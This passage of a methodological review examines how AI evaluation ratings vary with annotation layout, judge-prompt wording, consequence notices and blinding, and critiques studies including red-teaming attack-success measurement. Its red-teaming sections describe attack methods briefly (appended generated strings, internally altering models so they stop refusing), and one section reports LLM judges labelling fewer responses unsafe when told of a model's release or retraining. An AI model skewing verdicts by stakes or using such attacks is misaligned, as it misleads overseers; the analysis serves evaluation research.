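| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
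| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Asking about hate speech first on each tweet raised the share of tweets labeled hate speech by 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different tweets, but the smaller increase suggests that the follow-up rules mattered more than the order. The 1.4-point increase is also less certain than the published test ($t = 5.93$) implies, because it is only about twice the standard error for two independent sets of 9,000 labels.

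The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. People could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that separate yes-or-no questions make people consider each option. But some people tend to say "yes" whatever the question, so the higher percentages are not necessarily more accurate.

To see whether layout affects models, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate at detecting offensive language, at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the rest. Guessing would score 50%. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the single-screen models were in the middle.

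The differences look modest, though Kern and colleagues call them considerable. A model did no better on test labels from its own layout than on labels from other layouts, so there is little sign that it learned a standard specific to one layout. For hate speech, chance-corrected agreement between layouts was 0.75 to 0.84 for the models, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 for the annotators' majority labels. Much of the disagreement between the majority labels was probably noise from having only three annotators per tweet, and training on thousands of tweets averages out that noise.

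### Twelve prompts for one safety judge

Safety benchmarks usually give an LLM judge a single prompt and report the share of responses the judge labels harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much that share depends on the judge's prompt. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers using 12 different prompts.

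All the prompts defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Half had the judge assess the response claim by claim, and the other half had it give one overall verdict. Half also gave the judge the persona of a safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each combination. The table shows how often the judge called DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

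| Type of prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall verdict, expert persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall verdict, no persona | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The same responses were rated harmful almost three times as often under one prompt as under another. About four fifths of the variance in these 12 rates is within the rows, where only the wording differs. In the last row, for instance, the system prompt was "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" in version 2 and "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric" in version 3. The rate was 17 points higher with version 3.

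Zhang ran each prompt only once, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. Random changes in individual ratings mostly cancel out in a rate based on 400 responses, and version 3 gave the highest rate in every row.

The pattern also undermines a comparison between judges in the same paper. In a supplementary experiment, GLM-5 rated 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with about 8% or 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 received only version 3 prompts, while the other two received only versions 1 and 2. Elsewhere, Sonnet rated an average of 17% of responses harmful with version 3, so GLM-5 may be more lenient than Sonnet.

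Most of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the benchmark. The share of responses judged harmful in this category varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about such responses, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition of harm may add to the difficulty. "Actionable information" is a sensible test for instructions to make a weapon, but when someone asks for song lyrics, the harm lies in the text itself. A judge has to decide how to apply the definition to such requests, and a small change in wording may be enough to change that decision.

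The choice of prompt can also reverse a ranking. With version 1 of the claim-by-claim prompt with a persona, the harmful rate was 5.8% for Sonnet's own responses and 7.9% for GLM-5's. Version 1 of the overall prompt with a persona gave rates of 16.8% for Sonnet's and 15.0% for GLM-5's. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was more accurate.

### Rewording compared with repetition

Other studies separate the effect of wording from random variation between repeated runs. Yagubyan tested two prompts on ten questions with two judges, running each combination 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. The sample is small, and one prompt also added step-by-step instructions.

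*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw each item twice under each of two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The table gives the excess flip rate, which is how often verdicts changed between wordings minus how often they changed when the same wording was repeated.

| Task | Possible answers | Excess flip rate |
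|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Check a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. Including them lowers the coherence figure to 15.8 points and changes the others by at most half a point.

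Coherence ratings are so sensitive partly because a five-point scale has more borderlines than a yes-or-no question, and a move from 4 to 3 counts as a flip. But coherence still had the largest effect when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories. Across judges, the effect ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3 8B. Models from the same company may behave similarly, so the researchers also treated each company as one unit. In that analysis, only the effects for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded 2 points.

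People's ratings may depend less on the wording of instructions than LLM judges' ratings do. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave ten freelance annotators and five LLM judges the same sets of reworded instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judges' kappa was 0.89 when the wording stayed the same and averaged about 0.40 when it changed. The annotators' kappa across wordings was 0.80.

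The size of that gap is doubtful. Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, whereas kappa normally runs from −1 to 1. The usual rescaling turns an ordinary kappa of 0.6 into 0.8. If the judges' figures are ordinary kappas, the human advantage is about half as large as it looks.

Some of the rewordings also changed the criterion. One prompt used the criterion "understandable", and its supposed equivalent used "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal answer can be understandable without being easy, so a careful judge could answer "yes" to the first prompt and "no" to the second. Annotators gave pairs of prompts an average score of 76 out of 100 for how far they set the same task.

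### Telling a judge what its verdict will lead to

Gupta and colleagues compared their three judges' labels for the same 1,520 responses with and without a notice that the scores could lead to a model's retraining, removal or release. In the most prominent result, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses to HarmBench requests as unsafe with the neutral prompt, and 23.3% with the notice about release.

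Gupta and colleagues had predicted that the release notice would make judges stricter. This fall was the largest among the 72 comparisons in their main analysis, so chance probably exaggerated it. For requests from WildGuard, another safety dataset, the same notice slightly raised the share of subtly harmful responses that the same judge labelled unsafe, from 34.9% to 37.2%. There was an even larger fall, from 73.8% to 61.3%, when DeepSeek-V3 judged flawed answers to MT-Bench's ordinary questions, which the main analysis leaves out.

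The 72 comparisons come from three judges, three notices, four types of response and two datasets. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of them went in the lenient direction, and calculate that the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in a thousand. But they count comparisons with no change as lenient, and their full tables show only 56 even when counted that way.

| Dataset | Fewer unsafe labels | No change | More unsafe labels | Average change |
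|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

Six of the ten unchanged comparisons started with no unsafe labels, so a decrease was impossible. Unsafe labels decreased in 46 (74%) of the 62 comparisons that changed.

A bigger problem is that the comparisons are not independent, because all three notices are compared with the same run of the neutral prompt. If that run produced unusually many unsafe labels, the rate would seem to fall under every notice. Averaging the three notices avoids counting the run three times and leaves 22 comparisons in which the rate could have risen or fallen. It fell in 17. If these comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least 17 falls about 0.8% of the time. But they are not fully independent either, because the three judges labelled the same responses.

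The averaged comparisons showed a fall in all 11 cases for HarmBench but in only 6 of 11 for WildGuard, so the evidence for leniency is fairly good for HarmBench and weak for WildGuard. The average effect is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Gupta and colleagues report an average fall of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two datasets for each combination of judge and notice, but their full tables show falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points, with an overall average of 1.6.

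Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the notices influenced the judge even though its reasoning showed no sign of it. A program searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for terms such as "retrain", "millions of users" and "my verdict will", and found none. This search would miss a remark such as "the stakes are high in this audit".

A count of exactly zero is also surprising, because the list includes ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". Some of these words should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, perhaps in a sentence about drug production. Running the search on reasoning known to mention a notice would show whether the search works. Even if it does, a count of zero would show only that the judge didn't write about the notice in those terms.

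### Changes to the criterion and changes to its expression

The largest effects in these studies are hard to compare. Zhang's 24 points is the gap between the two most extreme of 12 prompts, and that gap tends to grow as a researcher tries more prompts. The table therefore shows the size of a typical difference, regardless of direction, where the published figures allow it.

| Change | Effect on the criterion | Difference in the share of labels |
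|---|---|---|
| Asking people about hate speech only after "offensive", instead of first | Narrows it | 7.3 points |
| Asking people about hate speech second instead of first, with both questions always asked | None | 1.4 points |
| Switching between two of Zhang's judge prompts, averaged over six models | Little or none | 5.5 points |
| Adding a notice about consequences to a judge's prompt | None | 2.3 points |

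Rewording a prompt seems to affect ratings at least as much as telling the judge that a model will be retrained, removed or released, although the judges and responses differed between studies. Gupta and colleagues used only one neutral prompt. To show that the stated consequences caused the leniency, they would need to test several neutral prompts and find that the leniency is larger than the differences between them.

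Zhang's claim-by-claim prompts are a partial exception to "little or none", because under them a response counts as harmful if any one claim in it is harmful. That rule should flag more responses than an overall verdict, but the judge rated 10.7% of responses harmful when it went claim by claim and 13.6% when it gave an overall verdict.

Consequences could justify a different threshold for doubtful cases, even though they don't change what a response contains. If a model is about to reach millions of users, missing a harmful response does more harm, so a judge might reasonably label more borderline responses unsafe. On HarmBench, the judges instead labeled fewer responses unsafe.

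Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when the criterion really changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and had a language model reverse the criterion without changing the response. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

The paper assumes that every verdict should have reversed, but that depends on how the model rewrote each criterion. If "advises the patient to see a doctor" becomes "does not advise the patient to see a doctor", every response meets exactly one of the two. If it becomes "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors meets neither, and its verdict should stay the same. The failure rate is therefore probably overstated, though Alloula and colleagues also found that judges changed too few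 labels when the definition of "unsafe" changed.

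## Evidence from existing ratings and red-team records

Ordinary data collection produces far more ratings than most experiments on human raters, which involve a few hundred people and a small set of texts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, with scores for 68,371 responses. The participants came from 75 countries, chose what to talk about and worked for about 70 minutes. A record like this shows how people rate answers to their own questions and is large enough to contain rare events, such as one person scoring the same response twice.

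Existing rating data seldom show why two scores for the same response differ. In PRISM, a response appears twice only if someone sends the same message again or a model happens to write the same text twice, and people don't repeat themselves at random. Participants had to hold six conversations each, so someone who kept opening with "Hello" may have been in a hurry. The other answers on the screen could also differ between the two ratings. An experimenter would choose which items to repeat, place them at random and keep the rest of the screen constant.

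### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM to ask whether ratings express preferences at all. In one example, a participant wrote "Hello" and the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant gave this same reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a scale from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect").

Ghafouri and colleagues favour an explanation from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Psychologists later showed that people also form preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues used these findings to define four categories of ratings, which they applied to 44 pairs of conflicting PRISM scores.

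| Category | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way, interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement fault | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators | 4 |
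| Real but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training | 1 |

The categories matter because averaging ratings helps with some more than others. If someone's opinion of the Kanye West answer varies with whether they think of it as balanced or evasive, the average of many ratings still describes something about them. We can also average their ratings of a greeting they have no opinion of, but the result doesn't measure a preference.

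Consistency doesn't prove that a rating measures the right thing. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste.

### What the 44 pairs can show

The 44 pairs can't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being contradictory. They started with 683 pairs of very similar items, with both items in a pair scored by the same person, and kept the 136 pairs whose scores were at least 15 points apart. The two responses were identical in only 65 of these pairs, and in 44 of those 65 they also came from the same model.

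The paper doesn't give the number of identical responses with scores less than 15 points apart, so the repeat-noise rate can only be given as a minimum. Of the 136 conflicting pairs, 71 failed the test for identical text, leaving 65 identical pairs with scores 15 or more points apart. At most 612 of the original 683 pairs could have passed that test, so the rate is at least 65 in 612, or 10.6%. It could be much higher. The pairs also aren't independent. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, with gaps of 40, 50 and 90 points, so one person probably supplied three of the 44.

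The paper also reports that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs, but this figure probably reflects preferences between different answers, such as scoring a good one 80 and a bad one 40, rather than inconsistency. In a robustness check, the rate was 54.9% among 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM showed people up to four models' answers to each opening message, which creates roughly 42,000 pairs of different answers to the same message. Such pairs probably make up most of the 43,933.

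After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers at a time, both from the model the participant had rated highest. In one of the 44 pairs of identical responses, a user thanks the model for its advice, and the model says it was happy to give tips on investing. The participant scored one copy 100 and the other 50. A model is unlikely to write the same sentence about investing in two separate conversations, so the two copies probably appeared side by side on one screen. The participant may have given one copy 100 to mark it as their choice, without meaning that the other was half as good.

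Other repeats may come from separate conversations, where the reply was shown with different alternatives. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might deserve 100 when shown with three clumsy greetings and 50 when shown with three friendlier ones. Kirk and colleagues also hid the numbers on the slider so that earlier scores wouldn't become anchors, which is sensible but makes a score harder to reproduce exactly. A swing from 10 to 100 still looks careless, but some of the pairs may be ratings of the same response in different contexts.

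The categories depend on the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues, who coded each pair for the type of content, the quality of the response and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They put all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, under "no real opinion". They take this strong link between content type and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, while acknowledging that content type informed the classification. But they had reasoned from the start that greetings give people nothing to prefer, so the link is largely a result of how they classified the pairs.

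### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The paper's second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The participants saw no responses and had to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer, so two ratings could differ because the raters imagined different answers.

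Each person rated every prompt once, in random order. Because no prompt was repeated, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. Across those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average, first prompt | Average, second prompt | Differences over 30 points |
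|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

These prompts are probably not equivalent. A language model wrote the PluriHarms prompts in sets of 11, each rising from harmless to clearly harmful, and Li and colleagues kept at most two from any set. If both prompts in a pair came from the same set, the model wrote them to differ in harm.

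The wording of the two app prompts gives another reason for doubt. One specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and includes no such limit. In a different pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid the risks as a reason for a lower rating. By the same reasoning, the two app prompts need not receive equal ratings.

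The reactor pair gives the best evidence that wording mattered. Both prompts ask how to manipulate boron levels while defeating safety measures, but the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power output. Random errors would mostly cancel across 91 people, so they are unlikely to explain a fall of 14.9 points in the average rating. Either the raters reacted to more alarming words, or they saw a real difference between the requests. Neither explanation easily accounts for the participant who rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

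In the other two pairs, the averages were almost equal, and random error in the ratings could explain much of the scatter. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, two ratings of the same prompt would differ by more than 30 points about 16% of the time. An error of that size is plausible because annotators' second ratings in the repeat test described earlier were within one point of their first on a five-point scale, and one point on that scale corresponds to 25 points here.

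The remaining four pairs each contain one prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues considered more harmful. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the participant rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers see this as a sign that the participant has no real opinion, since no coherent set of values would reverse the order. But random error in the ratings can also reverse it. In a pair about cruelty to a cat, the more graphic request scored only 5.9 points higher on average. Errors of 15 points would produce a reversal of more than 15 points about 16% of the time, and only 10% of participants showed one.

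### Does dropping inconsistent annotators change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that individual contradictions don't cancel out across annotators, because inconsistent annotators also give lower harm ratings. They report in the abstract that filtering out these annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

The detailed results give 11.3%, which is smaller than the published figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above the middle of the scale as "harmful". When they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The published figure probably adds the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but those 11 changes came from dropping the consistent annotators.

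Some verdicts would probably also change if the researchers dropped half the annotators at random. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they aimed for 64% of the prompts to come from the middle of the intended harm scale. A comparison with random halves would show how many of the 17 changes were related to consistency.

A further problem is how the study measures consistency. It sorts the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculates for each person and theme

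$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the same person's ratings}}$$

Ratings with a low ratio count as consistent. But prompts within a theme are meant to differ in harm, and people's average ratings did rise with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59). One annotator might rate five prompts about child safety 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as they become more dangerous, and use the same range for every other theme. This annotator's ratio would be about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues associate with weak or absent preferences. Another annotator might give about 90 to anything that mentions child safety and about 20 to anything about money. That annotator's ratio would be close to zero, although the first one paid more attention to what each prompt asked for.

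Annotators with low ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. This may be because people who react strongly to sensitive topics give high ratings throughout those themes, and ratings near 100 have little room to vary. The ratio and the average rating are strongly correlated (−0.65), but this doesn't show that unstable opinions make people lenient.

### The replies on inattention and noise

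Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that annotators gave contradictory scores because they weren't paying attention. They report that such scores persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that the contradictions depend on wording and type of content.

The first part of the reply is weaker than it sounds. PluriHarms put its two attention checks in a questionnaire on moral values before the 150 ratings, so passing them is little evidence that someone was still concentrating on the hundredth prompt. The second part relies on the PRISM categories, which the researchers assigned partly by content, and on the few pairs of PluriHarms prompts. Inattention would also explain the rating of 47 for a response that merely repeated the question, and the paper suggests that this annotator hadn't read the response carefully.

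Another objection is that developers can already model noisy raters, such as by estimating how reliable each one is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, but argue that a single measure of noise doesn't distinguish ratings with no opinion behind them from ratings that depend on the wording, and that the two need different remedies. That argument holds whatever the exact figures are. Their other reply, that the errors lean towards leniency and so won't average out, is much less secure because it depends on the inconsistency ratio. They leave open how common these problems are in other datasets and whether filtering would improve a trained model.

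Deliberately having annotators rate some items twice would settle some of this cheaply. The paper recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two ratings. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Choosing the items at random and showing the same competing responses both times would give a proper estimate of repeat noise. The repeats still wouldn't distinguish inattention from having no opinion, since either can make someone answer differently the second time.

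### Disagreement when everyone sees the same thing

Repeat noise is the variation when one person rates the same thing twice. Different people also disagree about the same material, and the UPHELD dataset shows how much. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected 153,578 labels from annotators who read conversations by professional scriptwriters. Each annotator saw the conversation so far, the writer's next line and an alternative, usually by a language model, without being told the source of either. Five people judged whether the alternative matched the writer's line in content and style, and whether it continued the conversation reasonably.

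The average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The annotators agreed most on two kinds of control item, a rephrased version of the writer's line and a randomly chosen line. This suggests that they understood the task and disagreed mainly about the cases in between.

Anyone comparing ratings from two existing datasets should expect this much disagreement even if context has no effect. As in the studies of online comments, many individual labels will differ because different people gave them. The difference between the two groups' average ratings is more informative if raters were randomly assigned to the groups, but in existing records they usually weren't.

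Pilot studies for UPHELD also support the idea that people sometimes have no preference to report. Subasic and colleagues first asked annotators which of two lines was more reasonable, but annotators struggled to rank them when both made sense. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question about each alternative.

Disagreement among annotators affects how good an LLM judge appears to be. One yes-or-no judge matched the annotators' most common answer 93% of the time when all five agreed, and about 76% when the most common answer had only two votes. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement marks difficult items. But part of the drop may come from the labels, because five different annotators could easily have produced another winner when the top answer had only two votes.

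### Red-teamers and the people who read their transcripts

Red-teamers' ratings are harder to interpret than annotators' ratings because red-teamers helped to produce the material they rate. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest detailed account, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. The work is old and the models were weak by current standards, but the paper describes clearly who rated what.

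Before each attack, the red-teamer wrote a short description of the plan. At every turn the model offered two responses, and the red-teamer picked the more harmful one. At the end, the red-teamer rated their success at making the assistant say something bad from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They assigned models at random and didn't tell the red-teamers which one they faced, so a model's name or reputation couldn't affect the ratings. Some versions tended to give evasive answers, though, and that difference in manner could still affect the ratings.

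Three other people then rated the attack's success on the same scale for each of 1,000 transcripts, half from a model guided only by a prompt and half from a model trained with human feedback. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was a kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

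These figures allow a rough estimate of how well attackers agreed with reviewers. Four raters form six pairs, of which three consist of two reviewers and three of the attacker and a reviewer. If the overall kappa is roughly the average over the pairs, and $x$ is the kappa between the attacker and a reviewer, then

$$\frac{3(0.55) + 3x}{6} = 0.49, \qquad x = 0.43$$

Attackers agreed with reviewers somewhat less than reviewers agreed with one another. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreement, and the paper gives no average score for each group on the 1,000 transcripts, so these results can't confirm whether attackers exaggerate their success.

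They also cannot show that taking part in the attack caused the difference. An attacker knows what they were trying to achieve, and may count a vague hint as a success because it was the hint they wanted. But the attackers and reviewers also differed in other ways. Most attackers came from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, while all the reviewers came from Upwork, where the researchers chose people they worked with more closely. The reviewers could also discuss examples in a shared chat channel, which may have brought their standards closer together.

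One of the study's main findings depended on the measure used. By the red-teamers' own ratings, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones. The researchers also scored the responses with a model trained on red-teamers' choices of the more harmful response. By those scores, among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack. The two measures may differ because people adjust their standards. A red-teamer who has struggled for four turns against a cautious model may rate a mildly rude reply as a success, but rate the same reply from a careless model as a failure. That struggle would not affect the automated scorer, but the scorer makes other errors.

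None of these studies is a fixed-response experiment on red-teamers. Researchers could run one by having the attacker, other red-teamers who know the attack plan, and red-teamers who don't know it rate the same finished transcripts. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of knowing the plan. Comparing the attacker with the others who know it would come closer to measuring the effect of having taken part, but attackers choose their own plans, so they can't be assigned to transcripts at random.

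### What counts as a successful attack

Many recent studies leave the rating of attacks to software. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only 13 used human annotation. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and another 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the program used to rate the responses.

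To see how much this matters, the researchers applied eight automated evaluators from the literature to the same responses. They sent 520 harmful requests to two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In one attack, they added a computer-generated string of text to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 resulting responses and counted 48 as successful attacks. The table compares four of the evaluators with those labels.

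| Evaluator | Labelled successes found, out of 48 | Other responses counted as successes | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 58 |

OpenAI Moderation found only 13 of the 48 labelled successes, although its overall success rate is fairly close to the human rate (5.6% against 4.6%). Comparing only the overall rates would miss this. All eight evaluators agreed on 89% of the responses, but mainly because most attacks plainly failed. Of the 122 responses that at least one evaluator called a success, all eight agreed on only 10.

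Different evaluators could also support opposite conclusions about which model was more vulnerable to attack. The HarmBench classifier found more successful attacks on Llama 2 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation found more on Llama 3 (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed little difference between the models. Only the OpenAI Moderation result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but it also has the clearest error behind it. The tool evaluated each response without the request, and it flagged 32 Llama 3 responses that the search for refusal phrases identified as refusals. Most were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons.

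Evaluators can disagree without any of them making an error. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some evaluators flagged the violence and others treated the story as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what the request asked and producing something that could cause harm. Their annotator used both standards, counting any set of steps for weapons or hacking as a success, even if it wouldn't work, but counting fake news only if it could do harm. Another annotator could reasonably have applied the standards differently, so the 48 successes reflect how one person applied one rule.

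Changing the evaluator also changes several things at once, including the definition of harm, the underlying model and how much of the exchange the evaluator reads. A simpler comparison kept one judge's scores, which ranged from 1 to 5, and changed only the cutoff for success. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

Even so, every evaluator rated a second attack far more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The second attack altered the models internally so that they stopped refusing.

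## Blinding and other ways to limit the effect

A red-teamer can't forget the plan behind an attack, but researchers can have someone who doesn't know the plan rate the transcript. They can also withhold or randomize much of the other context that shouldn't affect a rating. Where they can do neither, they can still use hidden checks to measure how much the context affects ratings.

### A rating protocol in seven steps

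1. Write down which context raters need for each criterion. To judge whether a film recommendation suits the user, they need the earlier conversation. To judge whether diet advice could hurt the user, they may need to know about the user's health. This step guards against showing too little, and against showing the same transcript for every criterion. It takes some planning, and longer transcripts take longer to read. The experiments with film recommendations measured part of the benefit.

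2. Remove the models' names from labels, filenames and the responses themselves, replacing "I'm Claude" with "I'm [AI model]". This stops reputation from affecting the rating. In the Queneau experiment, Haverals and Martin also kept any mention of AI out of the instructions for the unlabelled group. The work is cheap, except that a question like "Which company made you?" needs a separate test, because a rater who doesn't know the answer can't mark it. The benefit is well measured for "human" and "AI" labels. For people who see the names of rival AI models, it is only inferred.

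3. Randomise which response comes first. Each verdict may still depend on position, but position no longer favours one model systematically. Randomising costs nothing. Showing an LLM judge both orders and averaging the results, as described earlier, doubles the number of judgments. Swap tests have measured the benefit for LLM judges many times, while the evidence on people is thinner.

4. Give an LLM judge a new conversation for every item, and leave out any earlier score. This removes the influence of previous verdicts. If the instructions run to 1,500 words and each response to 500, judging 50 responses separately means processing 100,000 words, compared with 26,500 if they share one prompt. The gain in consistency is measured, while any gain in accuracy is mostly inferred. Human annotators should each get the items in a different random order instead.

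5. Have someone else grade what a red-teamer elicited. The red-teamer's own rating is worth keeping, because only they know exactly what they were after, but it shouldn't be the only one. A second reader costs extra time and has to read unpleasant material. The benefit is only inferred, from the somewhat lower agreement between attackers and reviewers.

6. Repeat some items without telling the raters. Repeats don't remove any error, but they measure repeat noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every rating this way would cost too much, and how small the repeated subset can be is an open question. To find people who misread a criterion the same way every time, a researcher has to ask annotators what they took it to mean.

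7. At the end, ask raters who they think wrote the responses. This takes a few minutes and shows whether hiding the names worked. Its value is also inferred, since a guess reveals a leak but doesn't repair the ratings.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Blinding has been standard in medical research since around 1950. In a clinical trial, the person who judges whether a patient's wound has healed or their angina has improved may know which patients received the new treatment. A few trials have had two assessors judge the same patients, one who knew which treatment each patient received and one who didn't, which comes close to a fixed-response experiment.

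Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. They compared the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment to the odds without it. This odds ratio is below 1 if the treatment helps. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors':

$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{unblinded}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{blinded}}}$$

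The average was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the treatments looked better to assessors who knew who had received them. Suppose blinded assessors record failure in 30% of treated patients and 40% of the others. If unblinded assessors also record failure in 40% of the others, a ratio of 0.64 means they record it in only about 22% of treated patients, which raises the apparent benefit from 10 percentage points to about 18.

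Part of the difference was general leniency. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones even among patients who did not get the new treatment. Among patients who did get it, they recorded 35% fewer. If the two figures had been equal, the leniency would largely have cancelled out when the two groups were compared.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A few changed labels can distort a comparison if nearly all of them go the same way, so high agreement between blinded and unblinded raters is weak evidence that the names don't matter.

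Ratings on a scale show a similar effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits on subjective scales by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).

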